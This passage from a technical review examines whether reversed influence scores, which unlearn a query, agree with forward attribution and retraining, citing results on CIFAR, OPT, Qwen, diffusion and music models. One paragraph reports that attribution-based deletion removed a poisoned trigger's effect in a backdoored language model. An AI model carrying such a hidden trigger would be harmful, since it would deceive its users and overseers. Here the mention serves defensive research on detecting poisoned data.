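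Neither experiment used gradient ascent. Ko and colleagues tested their practical method, called Forward-INF, by comparing its scores with those from adding the test data and retraining, using the same 30 groups. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation was 0.91 with 50 test images and 0.99 with 500. They did not compare Forward-INF with removal directly, but the two sets of results imply a minimum. If *x* and *y* have a correlation of *a*, and *y* and *z* have a correlation of *b*, then the correlation between *x* and *z* is at least

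$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If both comparisons used the same retrained scores, the correlation between Forward-INF and removal must be at least 0.76 with 500 test images and at least 0.32 with 50. The actual correlations could be much higher.

### Duplicates and other tests of Forward-INF

Forward-INF's strongest results are in leak detection, where the query is a copy of a training image and the method should rank that image first. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on all 20 images tested, while the influence function succeeded at most 45% of the time and TracIn at most 6%. Forward-INF took 0.3 minutes per query, and the others took at least 10 minutes. Its success rate was 95% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 88% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

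However, a duplicate is a weak test of reciprocity, because the exact forward and reversed scores always agree for a copy of the query. Finding the copy is also little evidence that the other examples are in the right order, and a program that compared pixels could find it without using the model. Ko and colleagues also recommend tuning the number of ascent steps on duplicates of training images, which is the same task as the test.

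Ko and colleagues attribute TracIn's failure to other training images whose gradients point in much the same direction as the duplicate's but are larger, so TracIn ranks them higher. A very small ascent step would also rank them higher, because it orders examples by the inner product that TracIn computes at the final checkpoint. Forward-INF must therefore succeed because of either larger steps, which the proof does not cover, or differences in implementation, such as whether TracIn used gradients from only the last layer. Tuning on duplicates may favour steps that find copies well but estimate the effects of removal less faithfully.

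Ko and colleagues also tried four other tasks:

- **Image generation.** They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on pictures of 20 objects and then generated new pictures of each. Forward-INF always ranked the fine-tuning image first, even among 20,000 candidates. This was some of the last data the model saw, which is the easiest to attribute.
- **Memorisation.** An earlier retraining study had found pairs of training and test images in which memorising the training image was important for classifying the test image. Forward-INF recovered the same pairs in the examples that Ko and colleagues show, but the strongest pairs were again near-duplicates.
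- **Wrong labels.** They unlearned a whole training set of 2,000 images and looked for the largest changes in loss. The influence function had to go through 75% of the images to find as many wrong labels as Forward-INF found in its first 300. The query was the training set itself, so this was a test of error detection rather than of swapping two different sets.
- **Facts in text.** Within a fixed time, Forward-INF found training examples that stated the queried fact with a precision of 0.165, compared with 0.137 for TracIn. It could check about four times as many examples per minute, so speed may explain the difference. An example that states a fact is also not necessarily the reason the model learned it.

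These results make Forward-INF look useful for finding related data quickly. Only the retraining experiments bear directly on whether the two directions agree.

### Asymmetry between single sentences

Swapping pairs in a language model gave less encouraging results. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) updated a model on one example at a time, starting from the original model each time, and recorded how its loss changed on each of the other examples. The results form a matrix with a row for each training example and a column for each measured example. If influence were reciprocal, the matrix would be symmetric.

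Influence was roughly symmetric for a small network that had learned to classify clothing and was then trained on single images of digits. It was generally asymmetric for Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, after training on sentences about invented things, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". The asymmetry seems to have been a matter of degree, since Matelsky and colleagues describe some of the fine-tuning results as symmetric and found more asymmetry when they put the same sentences in the prompt.

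The proof does not apply here because nobody re-optimised the model after each change. But unfinished training cannot explain the asymmetry on its own. A plain gradient step of size η on example *i* changes the loss on example *j* by approximately

$$-\eta\,g_i^{\top}g_j+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g_i^{\top}H_jg_i.$$

Swapping the examples leaves the first term unchanged at any point in training. It turns the second term into ½η²g_j^⊤H_ig_j, so a large enough step can break the symmetry. The Adam optimiser could also break it, because its first update would be about equally large for every sentence. Sentences with large gradients would then change a lot whatever the model trained on, which would give the matrix vertical bands. Matelsky and colleagues saw vertical bands, but also horizontal ones, which this would not explain.

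They had hoped for some asymmetry, because with symmetric influence a noisy example affects a clean one as much as the clean one affects it. But the asymmetry they found did not follow the logic of the sentences. After training on a chain of statements that A causes B, B causes C and so on, the model was no more likely to produce the correct conclusion than its reverse. The main lesson for attribution is that a one-step reversed score can differ from a one-step forward score even when both use the loss.

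### Transfer between tasks

The largest measured asymmetries come from experiments that changed thousands of examples at once. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, generated eight types of question from a collection of neuroscience papers. They fine-tuned language models on mixtures of these types, always leaving out the type they tested on. Every run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the types in the mixture. They used 94 mixtures to estimate how much accuracy on each type changes when another type replaces an average one.

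The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. For multi-hop questions, the model must combine two pieces of evidence, and for critiques, it must find flaws in a study's methods. The effects are in percentage points.

| Type A | Type B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | Multi-hop questions | +2.55 | +10.71 | 8.16 |
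| Definitions | Multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 | 6.51 |
| Critiques | Multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 | 5.88 |
| Critiques | Causal explanations | −2.37 | +3.11 | 5.48 |
| Definitions | Causal explanations | +2.49 | −2.25 | 4.73 |
| Matching terms | Causal explanations | −2.72 | +0.05 | 2.76 |

The largest gap between directions was 8.16 points (95% confidence interval 5.71 to 10.51), although both effects were positive. Of the 28 pairs, 14 had a clear gap and three had effects with clearly opposite signs. Results were similar for Mistral-24B, a model from another developer, with 13 clear gaps and four pairs with opposite signs.

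These findings don't contradict the proof, because the experiments drop several of its assumptions. For example, the proof assumes that the researcher measures the same function that training reweights, but Siboni and Rostami trained on the loss and measured accuracy. For open questions, they counted an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.85, so improvements below this threshold had no effect on the score. Some question types also had little room to improve. The model was already nearly perfect at matching terms to definitions, so training on causal explanations could hardly help there, while training on matching questions could still lower accuracy on causal explanations.

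A difference in scale between two losses can produce asymmetry even when the changes in loss are equal. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) deliberately uses an asymmetric measure, which compares a task's loss before and after a gradient step on another task. Suppose a step on either of two tasks lowers the other's loss by 0.02. If the losses started at 0.1 and 2, the relative improvements are 20% and 1%.

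A difference in scale alone cannot make one effect positive and the other negative. Siboni and Rostami define an effect by comparing each source with the average source for the same target. That average differs between targets, which could explain the opposite signs. We can undo this step using their published averages if we assume that the number of types in a mixture has no effect of its own. Definitions then raise multi-hop accuracy by 5.10 points, while multi-hop questions lower accuracy on definitions by 1.92 points. Definitions and causal explanations also keep their opposite signs. For critiques and causal explanations, both effects are now positive, at +0.03 points in one direction and +3.51 in the other. The largest gap grows from 8.16 to 10.73 points. The choice of baseline therefore explains one of the three reversals but not the asymmetry as a whole.

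The doses were also far from infinitesimal. Each type in a mixture supplied at least a seventh of the training data, and adding it displaced examples of the other types. Each run made only one pass over the examples, so training was unfinished and the order of the data could matter a great deal. In a separate experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy on multi-hop questions was 9.55 points higher when the model trained on critiques and then definitions than when it trained on the same examples in the opposite order. The difference rose to 15.12 points with a constant learning rate. However, Siboni and Rostami's predictions about order held for only one of five pairs of sources, so their map of effects does not generally predict the effect of order.

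The swap was also inexact. Reciprocity relates the effect of a set of training explanations on a set of multi-hop test questions to the effect of those same questions on those same explanations, but Siboni and Rostami measured the effect of different multi-hop questions on different explanations. This would matter less if the training and test questions came from the same distribution, as in Sundararajan and Krichene's theorem, but the training questions came from 88 older papers and the test questions from 22 newer ones.

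Even so, the results matter to anyone choosing training data to improve accuracy. Training on definitions improves accuracy on multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions lowers accuracy on definitions. A score that is the same in both directions cannot correctly predict both effects. A reversed score might still correctly describe small changes in loss, but that is different from predicting changes in accuracy.

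Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, found smaller asymmetries between languages. They fine-tuned nine models on one benchmark in one language at a time, then tested them on four benchmarks in 11 languages. When the benchmark stayed the same, training in Hindi or Bengali raised accuracy in other languages by an average of 0.97 points, while training in other languages raised accuracy in those two by only 0.72. For Romance languages, the corresponding gains were 1.35 and 1.52 points. The examples were translations of the same questions, so differences in subject matter probably didn't cause the asymmetries. The size of the gain depended mainly on the language being tested, which suggests that accuracy is easier to raise in some languages than in others.

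### Changing one choice at a time

The transfer experiments changed the measure, the dose and the length of training together, so they can't show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues separated similar choices in their study of counterfactual specifications, but they did not swap the query and the training example. They trained a logistic regression clothing classifier on 20,000 images until its gradient was almost exactly zero. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples under different definitions of influence. They repeated most of the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

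They compared rankings with *Kendall's τ*, which is the fraction of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the fraction that appear in opposite orders. In the table, the *logit* is the model's raw score for the correct class, and the *hard margin* is that score minus the highest score for any other class.

| Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
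| Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One gradient step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.058 |

For logistic regression, the rankings from one gradient step and from re-optimisation put 52% of pairs in the same order, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Taking five steps instead of one barely changed the ranking. This is a serious problem for reversed methods that use a few steps of plain gradient ascent. A small ascent step on the query ranks training examples almost exactly as small steps on the examples themselves would, but both rankings are nearly unrelated to the effects of re-optimising the model.

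That seems hard to reconcile with the correlation of up to 0.99 that Ko and colleagues found between gradient ascent and retraining. Their correlation was probably so high because their groups differed so much in label quality that almost any score sensitive to wrong labels would rank them in a similar order. Li and colleagues ranked individual examples, which had no such built-in difference.

The effect of removing an example also became less similar to the effect of giving it more weight as the extra weight grew. For logistic regression, τ between the two rankings fell from 0.980 at an extra weight of 0.00001 to 0.771 at 0.1. For the network, the rankings were unrelated, and the signs agreed for only 5% to 11% of examples, far less often than chance. Unfinished training might explain this low agreement. If the network was still improving, further optimisation would move the query's loss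 in the same direction whether an example gained or lost weight. Most signs would then disagree after Li and colleagues adjusted them to make the two changes comparable. A control run would separate this drift from the effect of the example.

These forward experiments do not show how the choice of behaviour affects reversed scores. Li and colleagues also tried a soft margin, which is a monotonic function of the loss, and it gave the same ranking as the loss because a forward ranking compares many values of one query's loss, and an increasing function cannot change their order. A reversed ranking compares changes in the losses of different training examples. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on one example from 3 to 3.1 and on another from 0.1 to 0.15. The first example's loss rises more, but its probability falls only from 0.050 to 0.045, while the second's falls from 0.905 to 0.861, so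 measuring probabilities would swap their order. Only the loss that the model trained on meets the conditions of the proof.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a better choice of behaviour leads to better results after retraining. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, used TracIn to rank the training images by how much they harmed performance on a trusted set, and deleted the worst 10%. The retrained model's accuracy rose by 1.06 points when they used the trusted set's loss for the ranking and by 3.20 points when they used its logits. But with a method based on the inverse Hessian, logits were worse than loss for detecting wrong labels.

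In the language model that had learned to give wrong answers after a trigger, deleting the top 10% of examples ranked by TracIn with the answer's logit cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%. Deleting all the poisoned examples had almost the same effect. A measure based on the answer worked much less well when the explanations were faulty. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, a plain inner product of gradients scored 0.24 at finding training examples with irrelevant explanations when it used the answer's margin, and 0.60 when it used the loss on the explanation.

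## Retraining tests on language models

Unlike the experiments above, Isonuma and Titov's both unlearned a query and checked the resulting ranking by retraining a language model. They used two methods. *UnTrac*, the forward method, unlearns one training corpus at a time by gradient ascent and measures how much the loss on an evaluation set rises. *UnTrac-Inv* reverses this by unlearning the evaluation set and scoring every corpus. In their main experiment, unlearning took about four hours per corpus for UnTrac and half an hour per evaluation set for UnTrac-Inv.

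"Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models" presents UnTrac-Inv as an approximation to UnTrac, since one step of plain gradient ascent on a batch containing every example gives nearly the same score in both directions. This approximation links the two kinds of unlearning, but it doesn't show that either matches retraining.

Their first test used T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four small synthetic datasets. The evaluation questions asked for the number after a given number. Two of the datasets taught this task, and two taught an unrelated one, counting the letters in a word. Within each pair, one dataset had answers in digits, like the evaluation set, and the other had them in words. They worried that unlearning might simply break the answer format, which would make every dataset with that format look influential.

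Retraining without each dataset in turn showed that the task mattered much more than the format. The published averages for UnTrac-Inv correlate with the retraining results at 0.98 in both this experiment and a second one with different tasks, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 for UnTrac and 0.71 and 0.49 for an inner product of gradients. But the test is easy because the four datasets fall into two obvious groups, and UnTrac-Inv got the order wrong within one of those groups in each experiment.

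### Eight pretraining corpora

The harder test used OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. Isonuma and Titov trained it on eight corpora of books, stories, news, web pages, Wikipedia articles and Hacker News posts, then left out each corpus in turn and retrained. In one setting every corpus had 40,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and in the other the sizes ranged from 16,000 to 96,000 sequences. The evaluation sets were ToxiGen (toxic statements about minority groups), WinoBias (sentences that pair occupations with gendered pronouns) and TruthfulQA (false answers to questions).

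The table shows the Pearson correlations with the retraining results. GradDot is the inner product of gradients at the final checkpoint, and GradCos divides it by the lengths of the gradients. The influence function uses a low-rank approximation to the inverse Hessian.

| Method | ToxiGen, equal sizes | WinoBias, equal | TruthfulQA, equal | ToxiGen, unequal sizes | WinoBias, unequal | TruthfulQA, unequal |
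|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot | −0.123 | 0.418 | 0.156 | −0.250 | 0.446 | −0.524 |
| GradCos | −0.050 | 0.524 | 0.447 | −0.337 | 0.496 | −0.401 |
| Influence function | −0.068 | 0.559 | 0.250 | −0.343 | 0.584 | −0.362 |
| TracIn | 0.207 | 0.082 | 0.591 | −0.187 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| UnTrac | 0.419 | 0.743 | 0.314 | 0.403 | 0.518 | 0.246 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.372 | 0.813 | 0.582 | 0.393 | 0.275 | 0.360 |

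Only the two unlearning methods had positive correlations in all six columns. UnTrac-Inv beat UnTrac in three of them, so its accuracy cannot come only from imitating UnTrac. However, TracIn matched UnTrac-Inv on TruthfulQA with equal sizes, and three of the gradient methods beat it on WinoBias with unequal sizes.

Eight corpora are too few to establish much more than this. With eight independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.45 to 0.85, and even 0.81 has one of 0.25 to 0.97. Isonuma and Titov acknowledge the problem, and they split each evaluation set into between 4 and 13 subsets and averaged the correlations across subsets. This reduces the noise from individual test questions, but every subset depends on the same eight corpora and the same retrained models.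 The standard deviations they report, often below 0.02 for UnTrac-Inv, reflect only which 10,000 sequences they sampled from each corpus for scoring, not the randomness of training.

The result for ToxiGen is particularly fragile. Two corpora, one of web pages and one of books, influenced ToxiGen much more than the others did, so they could dominate the Pearson correlation. With corpora of equal size, UnTrac-Inv's rank correlation on ToxiGen was only 0.118, compared with 0.421 for UnTrac and 0.337 for TracIn. UnTrac-Inv may therefore have identified the most influential corpora without ordering the rest correctly. On WinoBias its rank correlation was 0.854, so its good result there does not depend on one or two extreme corpora.

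### Optimiser, batch size and stopping point

Isonuma and Titov also varied the unlearning settings on ToxiGen, with equal corpus sizes. UnTrac-Inv reached a correlation of about 0.38 with Adam, 0.31 with Adafactor, −0.10 with plain gradient steps and −0.23 with RMSProp. Adafactor is similar to Adam but uses less memory. RMSProp rescales gradients as Adam does but does not average them over steps.

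The failure of plain steps fits the theory, since GradDot, which ranks data much as a short plain ascent does, had a similar correlation of −0.12. But plain steps differ from Adam's in length as well as direction. At the learning rate used, 0.00005, Adam's first step moves nearly all of the 125 million parameters by about that amount, a total distance of about 0.56. A plain step would move the model that far only if the gradient had a length of about 11,000, which would be extraordinarily large for a trained language model. The plain run therefore probably hardly moved the model, and the experiment doesn't show how well longer plain steps would have worked.

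Step length may also explain RMSProp's failure. In the standard PyTorch implementation, RMSProp's running average of squared gradients starts at zero and isn't corrected for that, so with the paper's settings its first step would be ten times as long as Adam's. If the gradient stayed constant, five steps would take the model about 6.5 times as far as Adam's would. Adam did much worse with longer steps. Its correlation fell to 0.14 when Isonuma and Titov doubled the learning rate and to 0.03 when they raised it tenfold. They suspect that RMSProp did badly because its updates are noisier, but every batch contained all the test examples, which leaves little noise to average out.

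Adam did best even though its dependence on the query breaks exact reciprocity. Symmetry alone doesn't make a score accurate, and Adam's scaling stops the parameters with the largest gradients from dominating the score. If the training data also constrain those parameters most tightly, the scaling works like a rough version of the inverse Hessian. It is rough because it comes from the query's gradients instead of the training data's.

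Adam's lead could also be partly luck. Isonuma and Titov used ToxiGen to choose the settings for all their experiments, so the best result there is likely to be somewhat inflated. WinoBias and TruthfulQA are fairer tests, although the experiments on them use the same corpora and models.

UnTrac-Inv did badly throughout with a batch size of 1. Changing the batch size also changed the number of steps, since one pass over 256 test examples takes one step with a batch size of 256 and 256 steps with a batch size of 1. With plain gradient descent, small steps on separate examples would add up to roughly one step on the whole set. Adam's steps do not shrink in the same way, so a pass with a batch size of 1 can move the model much further from the trained optimum.

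With the full batch, the correlation rose for the first several steps and then gradually declined. The theory predicts this decline for ascent without a retention term, because the growing damage to the model affects its loss on every corpus. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where gradient ascent either broke the model or barely changed it on most of the image sets tested. UnTrac, by contrast, became accurate and stable as the number of steps grew, so its success can't come only from approximating the effect of a small change.

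These sensitivities make the method awkward to tune in practice, because choosing the learning rate and stopping point by comparing scores with retraining requires the results that the method is supposed to estimate.

### Why the size of a corpus matters

When Isonuma and Titov left out a corpus, they replaced it with more text from the other corpora to keep training length the same. The result still depends on the share of the data that the corpus supplied.

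Let p_k be the share of corpus *k*, g_k the gradient of its average loss, and H the Hessian of the average loss over the whole mixture. Removing the corpus and filling the gap raises every other share by a factor of 1/(1 − p_k). At an optimum without regularisation, the weighted gradients of all the corpora sum to zero, so those of the other corpora sum to −p_k g_k. At the old parameters, the gradient of the new training objective is therefore

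$$\frac{1}{1-p_k}\sum_{j\neq k}p_j g_j=-\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\,g_k.$$

Multiplying by −H⁻¹ gives the first-order movement of the parameters, and multiplying that by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss:

$$F_k\approx\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\,c_k,\qquad c_k=g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_k.$$

In the three-number model, each number has a share of one third. For the 6, the formula gives a parameter change of −1.5, which exactly matches the change from 3 to 1.5 after retraining. The formula is exact here because all three numbers have the same curvature, so filling the gap restores the curvature that deletion removed. If the corpora differ in curvature, the formula is only approximate.

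An ideal reversed score, averaged over the texts in a corpus, estimates c_k without the factor in front. With eight corpora of equal size, omitting the factor doesn't change the correlation because it is always 1/7. In the unequal setting, the factor is 0.43 for the largest corpus, with 30% of the data, and 0.053 for the three smallest, with 5% each. Even if texts from a small corpus had three times as much influence on average as texts from the largest, removing the largest corpus would still have about 2.7 times the effect of removing the small one.

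Isonuma and Titov scored 10,000 sequences from every corpus, so their scores do not account for these differences in share. Multiplying each score by p_k/(1 − p_k) would account for them with no further computation. Omitting this factor may be one reason why UnTrac-Inv's correlation on WinoBias fell from 0.813 to 0.275 when the corpus sizes became unequal, but it cannot be the only one, since the correlation on ToxiGen rose slightly.

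The derivation also assumes a converged model, but 40,000 steps with batches of eight sequences cover the 320,000 training sequences only once. If training stops before convergence, the average gradient of the mixture, ḡ, is not zero, and g_k − ḡ replaces g_k in the change to the training gradient. The experiment then measures whether a corpus is better or worse for the query than the average of the mixture. Subtracting ḡ shifts all the first-order effects by the same amount when the corpora have equal shares, which leaves the correlation unchanged. But if the shares are unequal, the shift is larger for larger corpora, so even the corrected weighting could give the wrong order.

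### Attributing single passages

Ranking a handful of corpora is a much coarser task than finding the passages behind one output. Ko and colleagues ranked single texts in their fact-tracing experiment, but judged them by whether they stated the fact. Berdoz and colleagues retrained models to test their two-copy method, DABGO. It trains one copy of the model towards the query and another away from it, then ranks training passages by the absolute difference between their losses under the two copies.

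The researchers trained two small language models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For each generated text, they took ten ascent steps and ten descent steps, scaling the gradients by a diagonal approximation to the Fisher information matrix.

Their main measure was a variant of the tail-patch score. They took one training step on the top *k* passages and measured the absolute change in the generated text's likelihood, as a percentage of the original likelihood. They compared DABGO with BM25, which ranks passages by shared words; Gecko, which compares text embeddings; and TrackStar, the gradient method of Chang and colleagues.

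| Method | Wikipedia, k = 1 | Wikipedia, k = 5 | Wikipedia, k = 20 | Gutenberg, k = 1 | Gutenberg, k = 5 | Gutenberg, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 95.0 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 55.2 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 177.7 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 258.6 | 470.7 |

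In an ablation on Wikipedia with three passages, descent alone scored 22.5, ascent alone scored 83.4, and the two combined scored 101.2. The gain over ascent is consistent with the smaller step error of a central difference. Berdoz and colleagues instead suggest that ascent and descent capture complementary signals, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

These percentages look large because the likelihood of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes multiply. For a text of 100 tokens, an increase of 470.7% corresponds to an average gain of only 0.017 nats per token. On Gutenberg, even a step on random passages changed the likelihood by over 40%.

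The tail-patch score is also a one-step local test, so it favours methods like DABGO that rank passages by the effects of short updates. TrackStar divides each passage's gradient by its norm, so a large gradient doesn't raise a passage's rank, even though passages with large gradients move the model furthest in a single training step. TrackStar's low tail-patch scores therefore don't show that retraining without its top passages would have little effect.

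Both DABGO and this version of the tail-patch score discard the sign, so a passage that makes the output less likely can rank highly and still count as a success. A likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%, so the averages well above 100% must include large increases. The averages below 100%, including most of the Wikipedia ones, could mix increases and decreases.

Berdoz and colleagues took four outputs of the Gutenberg model, deleted the top 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method found for each output, and trained new models. Loss on the outputs was consistently higher after deleting DABGO's passages than after deleting those chosen by the other methods. DABGO's passages therefore seem to have supported the outputs on balance, even though its ranking ignores whether a passage supported or opposed the output.

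This is encouraging evidence that a reversed score can find influential passages, but it comes from only four outputs. The test also compared the reversed score with the other three methods but not with random deletion. The training passages overlapped, since each was 256 tokens long and started 128 tokens after the previous one, so every token of a deleted passage stays in the training data if the adjacent passages do. Methods that tend to rank adjacent passages together would have an advantage, because they would remove some text completely. Deleting whole books or chapters would avoid this problem.

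### Larger tests

The largest training runs based on a reversed score come from data selection. In *CoLoR-Filter*, Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on target data, such as books, and scored candidate web texts by how much the model's loss on each one fell. This is the reversed score with gradient descent in place of gradient ascent. They then trained a new model on the highest-scoring texts.

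Their derivation contains a form of reciprocity that holds for changes of any size. Let S be a set of training texts and D the target data. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log P(D\mid S)-\log P(D)=\log P(S\mid D)-\log P(S).$$

Learning from S makes D more probable by exactly the same factor as learning from D makes S more probable. This equality requires a learner that averages over all possible parameters, weighted by how well they fit the data, and it applies to the joint probability of all the texts in S. To get a practical method, Brandfonbrener and colleagues replace the average with a single trained model and score each text separately, which makes the score approximate.

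The score still worked well. When a pair of models with 150 million parameters selected web text for a model with 1.2 billion, the larger model matched the results of training on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens with 25 times less data when the target was books, and 11 times less when it was a set of multiple-choice tasks. These experiments show that a reversed score can identify useful data in bulk, and that scores from a small model can help a larger one. However, they test the addition of new data, and a text can be useful to add even if removing it would have little effect on a model trained on many similar texts. The score would also succeed in these tests if it mainly recognised text that resembled the target.

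Researchers have also scaled up forward unlearning, but without checking the results by retraining. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) unlearned 48 datasets from Llama-2-7B, one at a time. Whenever the model got worse on other data, they paused the gradient ascent and trained on that data until it recovered, which serves the same purpose as a retention term. Unlearning Wikipedia's mathematics articles raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics and from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics, but only from 5.9 to 6.0 on linguistics. The pattern is plausible, but only retraining could show whether a model that had never seen those articles would be equally bad at physics. Zhao and colleagues consider retraining impractical at this scale.

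Several larger studies in 2026 trained models on controlled data, but compared other attribution methods and included no reversed score. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) tested how well attribution scores predict the effects of 256 subsets of pretraining data on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. The best method had an average correlation of 0.16 to 0.18, depending on model size. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. The sentences ranked highly by influence functions were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction.

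Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, identified a problem that probably affects reversed scores as well. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and found that the evidence for a fact lay in a few tokens of each document, so averaging over the whole document obscured it. The usual loss made this worse, because its gradient is small for tokens that the model already predicts confidently, including those that state the fact. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where *p* is the probability of the correct token, and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens per document. In one experiment, where 50 documents taught each fact, these changes raised the share of correct documents in the top 50 from 1% to 100% when the score was an inner product of gradients.

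Unlearning that lowers a token's log-odds by 0.5 likewise raises its loss by 0.28 if the token's probability was 0.5, but by only 0.006 if it was 0.99. A reversed method could instead measure the change in each token's log-odds, using the forward passes it already makes. This would depart from the conditions of the proof, so only a comparison with retraining could show whether it improves the ranking.

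## Retraining tests on image and music generators

Random variation between training runs makes retraining tests on language models hard to interpret. The tests are clearer on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Two diffusion models trained separately on the same data turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. Serrà and colleagues deleted a random 40% of a model's training images, retrained it from scratch and generated images from the same noise, or *seed*, as before. The new images were strikingly similar to the old ones. So if deleting a much smaller, chosen set of images changes what the model generates from the same seed, those images very probably mattered.

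This comparison of images differs somewhat from the forward counterfactual, which uses the model's loss on the original image. A method can do well on one measure and worse on the other.

### Attribution by unlearning

Wang and colleagues used both measures in 2024 to test their reversed method, *attribution by unlearning* (AbU). To unlearn a generated image, AbU moves the trained parameters θ to

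$$\theta_{-q}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\hat H^{-1}g_q,$$

where N is the number of training images, α is a step size, and g_q is the gradient of the loss on the generated image. The matrix Ĥ uses the Fisher information to approximate the average curvature of the training loss. One very small step gives the same ranking as an influence function that uses Ĥ in place of the Hessian. Wang and colleagues keep only the diagonal of Ĥ, which ignores interactions between parameters. They also update only some of the weights that connect the text prompt to the image, known as the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers.

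Their model was trained on 118,287 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. For each of 110 generated images, they deleted the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs that a method ranked highest and trained a new model from scratch. Deleting AbU's top 500, or 0.42% of the dataset, raised the loss on the generated image as much as deleting about 57,500 photographs at random. Gradient ascent without the Fisher term did no better than random selection, whether it took one step or ten. This fits the earlier argument that ascent needs a correction for curvature.

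AbU's closest competitor was D-TRAK, an influence-function method for diffusion models. Their results on the loss were within a standard error of each other, but deleting the training images ranked highest by D-TRAK changed the pixels of the regenerated images more than deleting those ranked highest by AbU.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, then replaced AbU's diagonal matrix with EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation described earlier. The new version, AbU+, did better on every measure in the same test. The two versions differ mainly in their curvature estimate, so this is good evidence that a better estimate makes the reversed score more accurate.

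Both versions take over two hours per query because they compute the loss on every training image. The 2025 paper therefore also trains a small network as a fast substitute. For each of 5,000 generated images, AbU+ ranked the 10,000 most similar training photographs. The network, which takes image and text features as input, learned to place each generated image close to the photographs that AbU+ ranked highly. Attribution then requires only a similarity search, which takes about 19 milliseconds.

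| Method | Loss increase, 500 deleted (×10⁻³) | 1,000 deleted | 4,000 deleted | Pixel change, 4,000 deleted (×10⁻²) | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 | 4.05 | – |
| Similarity of DINO image features | 4.76 | 5.60 | 8.06 | 5.88 | 0.01 s |
| D-TRAK | 5.44 | 6.60 | 9.59 | 7.82 | 47 s |
| AbU | 5.57 | 6.75 | 9.78 | 6.07 | 2.3 h |
| AbU+ | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 | 7.54 | 2.3 h |
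| Fast search trained on AbU+ | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 | 6.27 | 0.02 s |

Random deletions of 500 to 4,000 photographs all raise the loss by about the same amount, probably because the image came from the original model and any other model fits it slightly worse. Far larger random deletions raise it further. After subtracting this baseline, deleting the fast search's top 500 photographs has about 76% of the effect of deleting AbU+'s top 500, compared with 59% for the same features before training. The search predicts only the order of the photographs, not the size of their influence, and it inherits any mistakes that AbU+ makes. A version for Stable Diffusion also learned to reproduce AbU+'s rankings, but retraining Stable Diffusion to check those rankings would have required too much computation.

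### Extension to music

In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) applied AbU to a text-to-music diffusion model trained on 115,000 tracks. They unlearned 40 training tracks one at a time and checked whether each track came first in its own ranking, but they did not retrain the model. Like the duplicate tests of Forward-INF, this check can expose a faulty calculation but cannot show that the other tracks are in the right order.

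The music test exposed two faults. Updating only the key and value matrices, which had worked best for images, gave the unlearned track an average rank of 103. Updating all the transformer layers brought it to first place. The other fault came from the silence that pads short tracks to about two minutes. When the model unlearned the silence along with the music, the average rank was 6,616.

Leaving the silence out of both the unlearning and the scoring solved this, but some very short tracks then ranked highly for many different queries. Choi and colleagues therefore left the silence out of the unlearning but kept it in the scoring. The proof of reciprocity supports their choice because it requires the loss on a training track to be the one the model trained on, which included the silence.

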